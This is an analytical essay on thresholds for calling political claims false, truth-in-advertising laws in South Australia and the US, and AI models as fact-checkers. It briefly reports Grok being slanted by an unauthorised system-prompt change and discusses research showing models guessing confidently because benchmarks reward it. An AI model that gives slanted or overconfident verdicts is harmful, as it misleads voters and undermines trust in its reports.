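If calling a true claim false is nine times as harmful as letting a false claim pass, the threshold for calling a claim false is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. A claim that is 80 per cent likely to be false doesn't reach it, because calling that claim false has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for letting it pass. At 95 per cent, the expected harms are 0.45 and 0.95, so the decision-maker should call the claim false. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, which is the balance of probabilities.

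The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. Courts refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and the formula can't measure the harm of wrongly suppressing a leaflet. But to use it, people who disagree about a standard have to say which mistake they think is worse, and by how much.

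One law can sensibly contain several standards of proof because some mistakes do more harm than others. A wrong request for a retraction embarrasses a party, which can still refuse, but a wrong conviction punishes someone, so the threshold for conviction should be higher. The same applies to a language model. If it gives a user the evidence along with its verdict, the user can notice a mistake, and a threshold not far above 0.5 may be reasonable. A platform that automatically hides any post the model calls false needs a much higher threshold.

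### "Unsupported", "false" and "lie"

The calculation above has only two options, and letting a claim pass is not the same as calling it true. A commissioner who dismisses a complaint doesn't certify that the advertisement is true. A model answering a voter's question has to state this distinction, because the voter may take any answer short of "false" as an endorsement.

The calculation changes if the model can also abstain. Suppose the penalty is 9 for a wrong verdict in either direction and 0.9 for abstaining, because abstaining leaves the voter without an answer. The model should then label a claim false only if the probability that it is false is above 0.9, label it accurate only if that probability is below 0.1, and otherwise abstain.

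A claim is unsupported when a search finds no evidence for it, and how strongly that suggests the claim is false depends on what records should exist. If a leaflet says that parliament passed a hospital closure law last year and the official register contains no such law, the claim is almost certainly false. If a leaflet says that ministers are secretly planning closures, an empty search shows very little, since a secret plan would leave no public record. A model that labels both claims "false" has put the burden of proof on the speaker without telling the user.

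Calling a claim a lie requires more than calling it false, because the speaker must have known or believed that it was false. Suppose the probability that a claim is false is 0.95, and the probability that the speaker knew this, if it is false, is 0.6. The probability of a lie is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. With a threshold of 0.9, a judge could call the claim false but not a lie.

A model can seldom become much more confident that a speaker knew a claim was false. The Scottish judges could call Alistair Carmichael's statement a lie because an official inquiry had established that he approved the leak he denied knowing about. Without evidence such as an inquiry's findings, an internal email or an admission, a model has only the public statement and perhaps its source. Malinauskas's post closely followed a news headline, which suggests a careless reading at least as strongly as an intention to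 deceive. The model can report that the claim is wrong and, if applicable, that the speaker repeated it after a correction, without calling it a lie.

### Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A threshold of 0.9 is useful only if claims that a model rates as 90 per cent likely to be false are in fact false about nine times in ten. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way at every level of confidence. If a model reports 95 per cent confidence that claims are false but is right only 70 per cent of the time, acting on its verdicts does an average harm of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 per claim at the nine-to-one ratio, compared with 0.7 for leaving the claims alone.

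Long Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, gave leading models very hard academic questions and asked for a confidence score with each answer. The models got most of the answers wrong while reporting high confidence, and their typical calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because its organisers selected questions that earlier models had failed, but a well-calibrated model would still have reported low confidence on hard questions.

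*Scaling Truth* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the task here. It tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Smaller models tended to be less accurate but more confident than larger ones. A newsroom or civic group that can afford only a small model may therefore get one whose confidence is the least reliable.

Models also guess when they could abstain, partly because developers have rewarded them for it. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). OpenAI illustrated it with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below apply a penalty for each wrong answer,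 with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | Score per 100 questions, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −651 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −212 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

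Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test instructions. A model told to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident would lose nine points for a mistake, and at 50 per cent it would lose one. The cost formula gives the same thresholds. A fact-checking system could use similar instructions, with a higher threshold for hiding posts than for answering questions. The instructions would help only if the model's confidence was reliable enough for it to follow them.

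Training models to reason at length does not necessarily make them better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no good answer, such as those that rested on a false premise or left out essential information. Models with extra training in reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than the versions without it. Political questions often have these defects. "Why did the government close four hospitals?" contains a false premise if the government closed only one, and a model that tries to explain the four closures has accepted the leaflet's claim.

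Newer models have replaced those in all four studies, so the figures don't show how well a current system would do. A good score on trivia also doesn't guarantee good calibration on claims about hospital budgets. An operator can measure calibration on political claims by running the model on several hundred past claims with well-documented answers, grouping its verdicts by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If verdicts stated at 95 per cent confidence were right only 80 per cent of the time, the operator should treat them as 80 per cent likely to be right, and a rule that requires 90 per cent would stop the system from acting on them.

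## Whether anyone should be the official judge of political truth

Some people think no official should judge political claims, however sensible the standard of proof. American courts have largely agreed. In 2014 and 2015, judges struck down laws against false campaign statements in Ohio, Minnesota and Massachusetts. Ohio's law punished only speakers who knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was, so in that respect it was milder than South Australia's section 113.

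The American argument has four premises:

1. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, so a state that restricts it must show that nothing less restrictive would work.
2. Officials who judge political claims will sometimes get them wrong, and may favour one side.
3. An investigation harms the speaker even if it finds no breach.
4. People can answer a false claim with a true one, and this "counter-speech" silences nobody.

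The conclusion depends heavily on counter-speech working. If true replies don't reach the people who believed the falsehood, there may be no remedy less restrictive than a law, and the state has a better case for passing one despite the risk of mistakes and bias.

### A lie about a medal

*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a lie unrelated to any election. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting in 2007 that he was a retired marine and had received the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military award. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made the claim about the medal a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In the opinions reproduced on FindLaw, six of the nine Supreme Court justices found the Act unconstitutional, but they gave two different sets of reasons.

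Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Laws on fraud, defamation and perjury punish falsehoods that cause some further harm, such as a lost reputation or a corrupted trial, but the Stolen Valor Act punished falsity alone, wherever the lie was told. Kennedy thought that a government with this power could compile an endless list of subjects on which lying was a crime, and he compared the result to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also found that the government hadn't shown that counter-speech would fail. People took Alvarez for a phony before the FBI started investigating, and after the lie came out, people mocked him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

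Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by one colleague, applied a less demanding test because lies about easily checked facts rarely contribute much to debate. He still worried that a government might prosecute selectively, charging a pacifist who falsely claimed to be a war hero but ignoring the same lie from its supporters. He thought that in politics a lie is more likely to change how people vote, but that prosecution is also more dangerous because it could change the result of an election. He left open whether a narrowly written law on campaign lies might survive.

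The three dissenters, led by Justice Samuel Alito, would have upheld the Act because it covered only deliberate lies about hard facts that the speaker knew personally. But even Alito thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on history, social science and other matters of public concern. All nine justices therefore accepted some version of the premise that officials should not judge truth, but they disagreed about whether it applied to false claims about military medals.

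Alito and Kennedy also disagreed about counter-speech. Alito argued that people can refute a false claim only if they have a reliable record to check, and the Defense Department had said it could list only certain top honours awarded since 2001. Kennedy replied that a prosecutor would also struggle without records. That is a good reply to people who favour prosecution, but it doesn't show that listeners will learn the truth.

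The facts were also unusually favourable to counter-speech. Alvarez's critics had plenty of time, the local press was interested, and nobody could dispute what his claim meant. A candidate who finds a false leaflet in voters' letterboxes the day before an election has neither the time nor the press interest, though the leaflet's meaning may be just as clear.

### The billboard about Steve Driehaus

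Steve Driehaus was an Ohio congressman, a Democrat who opposed abortion. During the debate on President Obama's health care bill, the Affordable Care Act, he insisted that he would not vote for it without an amendment banning the use of federal money for abortions, or for any part of a health plan that covered them, with a few exceptions. In March 2010 he voted for the bill without the amendment, and it passed 219 to 212. Three days later Obama issued an executive order intended to keep federal funds from paying for most abortions. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2015), the two sides disputed what the order achieved but agreed that it could not amend the Act.

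The Susan B. Anthony List, a group that campaigns against abortion, planned a billboard for that autumn's election that would read "Driehaus voted FOR taxpayer-funded abortion." Driehaus's lawyer threatened the billboard company with legal action, and it refused to display the message. He also complained to the Ohio Elections Commission.

Nobody disputed how Driehaus had voted or what the Act contained. According to a passage of the ruling quoted by Reason, Driehaus argued that nothing in the Act's text appropriated money for elective abortions. But the Act let people use federal subsidies to buy insurance plans that covered abortion, as long as insurers paid for the abortions from separate funds. Whether that is "taxpayer-funded abortion" depends on whether one counts money that supports a plan or only money that pays for the procedure. Before the vote, Driehaus had wanted the first, stricter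 rule.

Three official bodies considered the claim, and their answers don't fit together easily:

| Decision | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of the Ohio commission, October 2010 | Was there probable cause to find a false statement? | Yes, but the panel was divided |
| Federal district court, August 2011 | Did the Act provide for taxpayer-funded abortion? | No |
| Same court, January 2013 | Could the claim be defamatory? | No, even if it was false |
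| Federal appeals court, March 2015 | Had the group defamed Driehaus? | No: the claim was not devoid of truth, and the group had not made it with actual malice |

Judge Timothy Black made both district court decisions. In the 2011 ruling, he wrote that the Act's express language did not provide for taxpayer-funded abortion, and added, "That is a fact, and it is clear on its face" (quoted in the National Catholic Reporter's *Court rules against Susan B. Anthony List*). The appeals court upheld the result of the 2013 decision but rejected its reasoning, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Constitutionality of Proscriptions on False Statements About Candidates* (2023).

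The appeals court applied Ohio's defamation law, under which a statement isn't false if it has some truth in it, even if it also misleads. A South Australian commissioner would have had to ask whether the billboard was inaccurate and misleading to a material extent, and might have reached a different answer. Still, one experienced judge considered the claim plainly wrong, and three others found some truth in it. This disagreement is fairly good evidence for the premise that officials can err, and it can be explained without assuming that anyone was biased.

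### Why Ohio lost

Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, but the group's lawsuit against the commission continued. Lower courts dismissed the suit because nobody was prosecuting the group any longer. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously revived it, and the case went back to Black.

In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Ohio Elections Commission* (Black, 2014), Susan B. Anthony List objected to the government deciding whether its political claims were true. The group said it was not claiming a right to lie. Judge Black accepted this argument and struck down Ohio's law against false political statements. Black wrote that lies have no place in politics, but that there is sometimes no clear way to tell a political lie from the truth, and that the commission might punish a candidate for a true statement a few days before the vote.

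Much of the opinion concerns the harm an investigation does by itself. Anyone could file a complaint, and the commission then had to hold a hearing. If a panel found probable cause, which was a low standard, the complainant could demand to see the opponent's confidential communications. A substantial share of voters took that preliminary finding as the state's verdict on the speaker's truthfulness. Black took this description from a brief by Ohio's own attorney general, which makes it more persuasive than the same criticism from the group.

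The appeals court agreed in Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. Chief Judge Guy Cole accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found five faults in how the law pursued it. Section 113 avoids some of them:

| Fault in Ohio's law | Position under section 113 |
|---|---|
| It did not guarantee a decision before the election | Neither does section 113 |
| It gave frivolous complaints a hearing | The commissioner can reject a complaint without one |
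| It covered trivial falsehoods, even about a candidate's shoe size | The inaccuracy must be material |
| It covered messengers, such as the billboard company | They have a defence if they had no part in the content and could not have known |
| It hurt campaigns that had broken no law and missed some that had | Preliminary findings are not public, but late decisions can still miss offenders |

An American court would probably still strike down section 113. It restricts speech on a particular subject, which is enough to trigger the strictest test, and it applies to speakers who honestly believed what they said. But the comparison shows that much of the case against Ohio's law was about procedure, and a legislature could fix those faults and still keep an official judge.

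The rulings from Minnesota and Massachusetts are harder to explain that way. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), groups that campaigned against school-funding proposals challenged a Minnesota law on false statements about candidates and ballot questions. A federal appeals court held that the law wasn't necessary at all, so narrowing it couldn't save it. *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015) concerned brochures alleging that a Massachusetts legislator had chosen convicted sex offenders over families. The legislator sought criminal charges against Melissa Lucas, who chaired the committee behind the brochures. The state's highest court held that the law, which dated from 1946, violated the state constitution. An Australian court might well have treated the accusation as an opinion, like the "soft on crime" label in *Hanna*, and never reached the constitutional question.

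### The Australian reply

Kris Hanna lost his case, but no Australian judge doubted that a court could hear it. Australia's implied freedom of political communication limits what parliaments may do but, unlike the American First Amendment, does not give each speaker a personal right. It exists so that voters can choose their representatives freely and with adequate information.

In *Cameron v Becker*, a Labor official convicted over the party's claim that 363 schools might close argued that section 113 infringed the implied freedom of political communication. The Supreme Court of South Australia rejected the argument in 1995. It regarded materially false advertising as a threat to the informed choice that the freedom protects, and thought the section's limits on speech were proportionate to that threat.

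The High Court has since developed a more structured test. A court first establishes that the law burdens political communication and that its purpose is compatible with representative government. It then goes through three steps:

1. *Suitability.* The law must have a rational connection to its purpose. Section 113 aims to stop material falsehoods from misleading voters, and it makes advertisers withdraw or correct them, so this step should be easy.
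2. *Necessity.* There must be no obvious and compelling alternative that would achieve the purpose as well with a smaller burden on speech. Counter-speech comes in here, but it counts only if it would work about as well as a withdrawal or retraction.
3. *Adequacy of balance.* The burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit. The limits to statements of fact, to advertisements and to material errors all help at this step.

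American and Australian judges both consider less restrictive remedies, but they differ in how they resolve doubt about whether those remedies would work. Kennedy required the government to show why counter-speech would not suffice, while an Australian court would want to see that counter-speech was a real substitute before it struck down the law.

The High Court has never ruled on section 113. It came close in *Ruddick v Commonwealth* (2022), when a majority upheld a law that stopped a newer party from using a word in an established party's name. The majority accepted that a parliament may try to reduce confusion among voters. But a party name on a ballot paper is much simpler than a claim about hospital budgets, so the case supports the purpose of section 113 more than its method.

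In an interview summarised in Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising Laws*, former South Australian premier Jay Weatherill gave a more practical reply to the argument about counter-speech. He said that when one party makes a claim and the other denies it, nobody knows what is true, so it matters that an independent authority can say. Voters expect an opponent to dispute a claim whether it is true or false, so a finding by someone with no stake in the result gives them new information.

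But Weatherill also pointed out that campaigns are about energy, health, the economy and the environment, and an electoral commissioner may know little about any of them. Another former minister, John Rau, thought a commissioner could judge some claims but not others. A commissioner can check whether there is a record of a person saying certain words, but people can go on arguing about what the person meant.

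### What the interviews can establish

The American premises about error, bias and investigation are partly predictions, which can be checked against four decades of experience in South Australia. The best evidence comes from Ng, who conducted 34 interviews in 2024, mostly in South Australia. The interviewees included five former premiers, five electoral commissioners and eight party directors or secretaries, along with ministers, members of parliament, lawyers and advocates.

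The South Australian interviewees all said that the law did not chill legitimate speech and that judging advertisements had not damaged the electoral commission's reputation for impartiality. Canberra's interviewees said the same of their commission's reputation after one election. Campaigning was certainly harsh; David Gully, a former deputy commissioner, called the 2022 state election probably the most "spiteful" he had seen.

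These people are insiders, though, who ran the parties, held office under the law or administered it. Several had helped build the system they were assessing. Ng recruited them by approaching suitable people and asking them to suggest others. That is a reasonable way to reach party officials, but it would miss a residents' group that dropped a true claim because it couldn't afford a lawyer. The study can show that major parties have adapted to the law, but it can't rule out that the law has deterred others.

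A former party official said that the party had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping material over a single word or sentence because it feared an adverse finding. This example is hard to classify without knowing whether the wording was false. If it was, the law kept it from misleading voters, but if it was merely arguable, the law had a chilling effect, though one that a large party could afford.

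The evidence on reputation has a similar limit, because it shows respect for the commissioner among politicians, not among a sample of voters. The commissioner, Mick Sherry, thought the law worked well but said it drew the office into political argument. After some findings, the successful complainant told the media that the independent umpire had found that the other side lied. This attributed to the office an accusation it hadn't made, since section 113 applies whether or not anyone knew the statement was false, and a commissioner never has to find that anyone lied.

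Commissioners elsewhere did not want the job. The Victorian commissioner, Sven Bluemmel, and two former senior officials told Ng that an electoral commission should not administer such a law, and Matt Phillips, acting commissioner in New South Wales, agreed. They worried that the work would compromise their impartiality and the quality of the election, since complaints would arrive when staff were busiest. Liz Williams, a former Victorian deputy commissioner, recalled that people had questioned the commission's impartiality over a political finance matter at a recent election.

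Sherry's experience deserves more weight than these forecasts on whether a commission can do the job, but the forecasts may be right about Victoria and New South Wales. South Australia's commission took on the role in 1985, before social media and before activists began harassing election staff, as Phillips said happened in New South Wales in 2023. A commission that started now would not have trust built up in easier years. Surveying voters before and after a prominent ruling, and separating the results by party, would test the point much better than interviewing politicians, and the surveys would be cheap to run.

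### The argument applied to a company's model

Suppose the judge is a language model. A company trains it, and users ask it about political claims, but it cannot fine a party or order a retraction. Some of the American premises apply to this kind of judge better than others.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so a company that publishes a model's verdict on a party's leaflet does not violate the party's First Amendment rights, and the amendment may even protect the company. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it also treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry and how to present them as expression. It is less settled whether a model's answers count as a company's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case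 about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Asking a chatbot about a claim avoids most of the harm of an investigation. Whoever made the claim faces no hearing and hands over no documents, but also loses the chance to respond, which even Ohio's process provided. The harm returns when a platform attaches a model's verdict to a post, because readers may mistake a quick automatic label for a considered finding, as Ohio's voters did with probable cause.

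The worry about error and bias applies fully to AI companies. A company has its own interests, since it wants customers, lobbies, and may depend on government contracts. Nobody elects it, and a party that disagrees with its model has no court to go to. One clear advantage of a model over an electoral commissioner is that it can draw on sources about energy, health and economics in the same afternoon. How often models misjudge political claims, and whether their mistakes favour one side, are empirical questions.

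It can take little to slant a model's answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and then started publishing those instructions. By contrast, slanting South Australia's findings would require influencing a commissioner who gives reasons to the parties and may have to defend them before a judge.

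The counter-speech argument changes most when applied to AI models. A model that answers a voter's question with evidence is itself engaging in counter-speech, so the strongest American argument against official judges supports fact-checks by models. It doesn't support refusals, which add nothing to the debate. The argument also assumes that many people are speaking. Kennedy could rely on bloggers, reporters and a fellow board member, each making up their own mind, to expose Alvarez. If a few models answer most people's questions, each user receives a wrong answer in private, without other independent speakers there to correct it.

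A useful answer about the Driehaus claim would report that he voted for the Act, that the Act did not appropriate money for elective abortions, and that it allowed subsidies for plans covering abortion while requiring separate payment. It would add that Driehaus had demanded a stricter ban and then voted for the Act without it. With these facts, a reader could judge the billboard. A bare "false" would have repeated Black's 2011 view to every user who asked, four years before the appeals court found some truth in the claim.

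### What the companies have published

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for this, and the two sets have much in common. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, makes an objective point of view the default. A model should describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence. It should not pursue an agenda, either openly or by leaving out inconvenient facts. When OpenAI described its tests for political bias in October 2025, it listed a model expressing political opinions as its own as one form of bias.

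Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. It says Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, and should use neutral rather than loaded terms where it can. This reticence applies to questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will not welcome it.

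Both companies separate facts from values, much as section 113 separates facts from opinions, and they have the same difficulty. Their rules work well for a false closing time at a polling place, and for a question about whether abortion is wrong. They give less guidance on "taxpayer-funded abortion", because people who agree on what every clause of the Act says still disagree about whether the phrase is accurate. Each company also interprets its own rules. Outsiders can compare the rules with the model's answers, but they can't appeal.

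### The federal government as a customer

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

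The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and obtain documents from the seller, including its acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Users must have a way to report answers that breach the principles. For some purchases, an agency may ask for more, such as information about training and bias test results. The order lets a company comply by disclosing its instructions and evaluations, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

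These rules apply to procurement, and under the order the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A customer may reasonably refuse to buy a model that gets history wrong. The truth-seeking principle is close to what the companies already promise, and disclosure is a mild way of enforcing neutrality.

The problem is who decides what counts as neutral. The order's examples of ideology all come from one side of American politics, and they include unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of extensive research as well as political dispute. An official who can end a contract over such answers is judging political truth without the hearing or the clear and convincing evidence that Ohio required. Companies may also prefer to maintain one model for everybody, in which case a condition meant for federal employees would affect what the public reads. In *Agency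 for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, a 2013 case about health funding, the Supreme Court held that the government may not use conditions on its money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. That principle would probably matter if an agency tried to use its contract with a company to control the company's public chatbot.

### Whether a company should give its own view

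An AI company could choose not to be neutral. Newspapers endorse candidates, and American law protects their right to do so. Defenders of the Florida law in *Tornillo* argued that a handful of owners had come to control the press, much as people now worry about a handful of AI companies, but the court struck down the law. Openness is another reason to let companies take sides, because someone who knows that a chatbot has a conservative or progressive outlook can allow for it, whereas a slant in an apparently neutral answer is hard to notice. A rule requiring balance can also do harm if a model presents a well-supported finding as one opinion among several to avoid offending anyone.

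The case for chatbots holding back rests on how people use them. A newspaper prints its endorsement on a page that readers recognise as opinion, and rivals can quote it and reply. A chatbot gives its view in a private conversation that no opponent sees, often to someone who came for help with a tax form or an essay. One company's chatbot may have millions of these conversations in the week before an election. Even an honest view would reach further than any editorial writer's has, and it would come from a source that many users consult because they expect it not to take sides.

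The first case is legally stronger in the United States, but the second seems a better guide to what companies should do, as long as it covers only questions that evidence can't settle. A model doesn't need to tell a voter whether the Affordable Care Act was a good law or whether Driehaus deserved to lose. It should still tell users who would rather hear otherwise that the Act contained no appropriation for elective abortions, and tell Driehaus's admirers that he had wanted a ban the Act didn't include.

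## Who complains, how often complaints succeed, and how they are used as tactics

People and AI systems that judge political claims usually judge claims that someone else has selected. Ohio's commission examined a billboard because Driehaus complained about it, and chatbots assess the posts that users paste in. In South Australia, complaining about an advertisement takes time and evidence, and the advertiser's opponents tend to have the most of both. The resulting statistics therefore reflect who complains as well as what the advertisements say.

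### South Australia's figures

The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) has published a breakdown of outcomes for the 2018 and 2022 state elections. Its report on 2018 and *Chapter 6* of its report on 2022 both count alleged breaches of the Act, so their figures for misleading advertising can be compared. The 2010 figures come from Farrell (2026), *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn’t everyone else?*, and can't be used to calculate a rate.

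| Election | Complaints of misleading advertising | Breach found | No breach | Too little evidence to assess | Upheld, of all complaints | Upheld, of those assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 63 | Not given (2 requests for removal) | Not given | Not given | – | – |
| 2018 | 38 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 39% | 63% |
| 2022 | 117 | 24 | 83 | 10 | 21% | 22% |

In 2018, ECSA listed 43 outcomes for 38 complaints: seven requests for a retraction, nine requests to stop publishing, one other remedy, three warnings, nine findings of no breach and 14 complaints it could not assess. Some complaints evidently led to more than one request. Subtracting the nine findings of no breach and the 14 complaints that could not be assessed from the 38 complaints leaves 15 breaches. The 2022 outcomes add up exactly to 24: nine retractions, 11 requests to stop publishing, two other remedies and two warnings. A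 breach here means one found on the balance of probabilities, the standard ECSA gives in both reports, although the Act does not specify one.

The upheld rate, the share of complaints in which the regulator found a breach, roughly halved between the 2018 and 2022 elections. Unassessed complaints can't explain the fall. Even if all ten in 2022 had been upheld, the rate would have been 29 per cent, below the 39 per cent for 2018, which counts all 14 of that year's unassessed complaints as failures. But the number of breaches rose. A critic of the law can conclude from these figures that the complaints got worse, and a supporter can conclude that the advertising did.

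Some other published figures don't match the table. Farrell gives 122 objections and 12 requests for removal in 2022. The 122 probably reflects a later recount, since ECSA's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026) puts alleged breaches of every kind at 222 instead of 218, and 55 per cent of 222 is 122. The 12 doesn't match any figure in the commission's breakdown. Dividing requests for removal by objections gives 10 per cent for 2022, about half the success rate in the table, and 3 per cent for 2010. These two results don't show that complaints became three times as successful, because a complaint can succeed without a request for removal and ECSA changed its counting method between the 2014 and 2018 elections.

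In *Doing Democracy Better* (2019), Alan Renwick and Michela Palese of University College London counted at least 27 requests for withdrawal or retraction during and between the six elections from 1997 to 2018. ECSA's breakdown for 2018 lists 16 such requests. If both counts treat repeated requests the same way, the 2018 election accounted for more than half of the known requests over those two decades.

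The day before the March 2026 election, Farrell wrote that there did not seem to have been any reported retraction or objection. That doesn't justify entering a zero in the table, because findings can go unpublished and polling day was still to come. *One Nation accused of handing pre-filled how-to-vote materials* (Cove, 2026) reports a different category of complaint, made on polling day, that volunteers for One Nation, a right-wing populist party, were handing out how-to-vote material already filled in.

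On 1 May, the Premier of South Australia (2026) announced an independent review of the election. The terms of reference in the Attorney-General's Department's *2026 state and voice election review* include the timeliness and consistency of decisions on misleading advertising, and whether the commission "appropriately considered and acted upon" complaints, which suggests that some were made.

ECSA doesn't separate the parties' complaints from those of voters, so the best information about who complains comes from individual cases. In 2022 the Liberals objected to a Labor advertisement claiming that ambulance "ramping", the queuing of ambulances outside full emergency departments, was "worse than ever". Farrell reports that ambulances spent 1,522 hours ramped that February, compared with 2,868 the previous October. The commissioner had Labor withdraw the advertisement and publish a retraction.

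In 2018 the commissioner found against both Liberal and Labor politicians. The finding against Steven Marshall, then the Liberal opposition leader, concerned his claim that the party's energy policy would save households more than $300, when many of the savings would have happened anyway. SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reported a similar finding against a Labor senator. Mike Rann, a former Labor premier, says in an interview with Ng, collected in McKinnon's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024), that breaches often come from groups other than the major parties.

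### Canberra, Ohio and New Zealand

The parties that Ng interviewed about the 2024 election in Canberra remembered three complaints:

| Party | Complaints made | Complaints received |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 0 | 3 |
| Liberals | 1 | 0 |
| Greens | 0 | 0 |
| Independents for Canberra | 2 | 0 |

The commissioner upheld one of the three complaints, about the words on abortion attributed to Leanne Castley. Three complaints are too few to give a success rate, and the interviewees may not have known about complaints from ordinary voters. All three were against Labor, the governing party. Labor may have run the only doubtful advertisements of the campaign, or it may have decided not to complain about anyone else's.

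Some of the crudest falsehoods in Canberra produced no complaint that the commissioner could act on, because there was no known advertiser to pursue. Ash van Dijk, Labor's secretary in the territory, told Ng about anonymous letters, some handwritten, including one, delivered to a whole suburb, which said the government would knock down all the houses to build apartments.

The Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, which revived the lawsuit about the billboard, cited the group's estimate that Ohio's commission handled about 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year. Ohio has roughly six times as many people as South Australia, so 117 complaints in a single South Australian campaign is a lot by comparison. But an Ohio complainant had to allege a knowing or reckless falsehood, which probably discouraged some people. The estimate also doesn't include outcomes, so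 it can't be used to calculate how often complaints were upheld.

New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) received 11 complaints about advertisements in the 2017 general election and upheld none. ASA's *2017 Election Advertising Complaints* (2017) records that the chair of the complaints board found no grounds to proceed with seven, the board rejected three, and one ended in a settlement. Eight complaints concerned the National Party, which was then in government. One complaint was about sexism rather than truth. The complainant objected to an Electoral Commission poster that compared voting with choosing a lipstick.

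A finding of no breaches in New Zealand doesn't mean that a South Australian commissioner would have found none there, since the ASA's code gives advocacy extra latitude. The rate also depends on whether a regulator counts complaints or advertisements. The ASA's *Annual Report 2022* gives 843 complaints about 345 advertisements of all kinds, 19 of them political. Advertisers had to change or remove 102 advertisements, or 30 per cent. The share of complaints upheld could be different, because some advertisements drew many complaints, including one about vaccination that drew 29.

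### Flooding, publicity and lawyers' letters

People lodge strategic complaints mainly to distract, delay or embarrass an opponent. Sam Hooper, a lawyer and Liberal volunteer, told Ng that in 2018 and 2022 each party put in multiple complaints to "bog the other side down". This can work even if every complaint fails, because the commission asks the advertiser for a response before deciding. A major party has lawyers ready to respond, but an independent candidate may have to do it personally in the last fortnight of a campaign.

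Handling complaints also takes up the commission's time. In InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’: SA electoral staff worn out running three polls* (2022), commissioner Mick Sherry said the office had too few staff to manage the complaints in 2022. Farrell reports that earlier commissioners said the work took almost all of their time, and that the commission planned for 2026 to double the number of staff investigating claims. A member told the Parliament of South Australia (2015) that after the 2014 election the commissioner at the time had suggested that parliament consider removing the rule on misleading advertising.

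The Ohio attorney general described a related tactic in a brief that the Supreme Court quoted in 2014. Complainants could time their submissions "to achieve maximum disruption of their political opponents", knowing that the commission would probably not decide the merits until after the vote. Because the description came from the state's own lawyer, it is quite strong evidence that the incentive existed, though it doesn't show how many complainants acted on it.

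Publicity is the more valuable benefit. Sherry told Ng that successful complainants can present a finding as proof that the other side lied, though a finding doesn't prove that. Sometimes a party doesn't wait for the finding. On the eve of the 2024 by-election in the Adelaide seat of Dunstan, Labor complained about a Liberal advertisement. Shteyman reports in *Libs withdraw election ad after 'unusual' intervention* that the commission then posted on X, tagging the Liberals' account and asking the party to get in touch.

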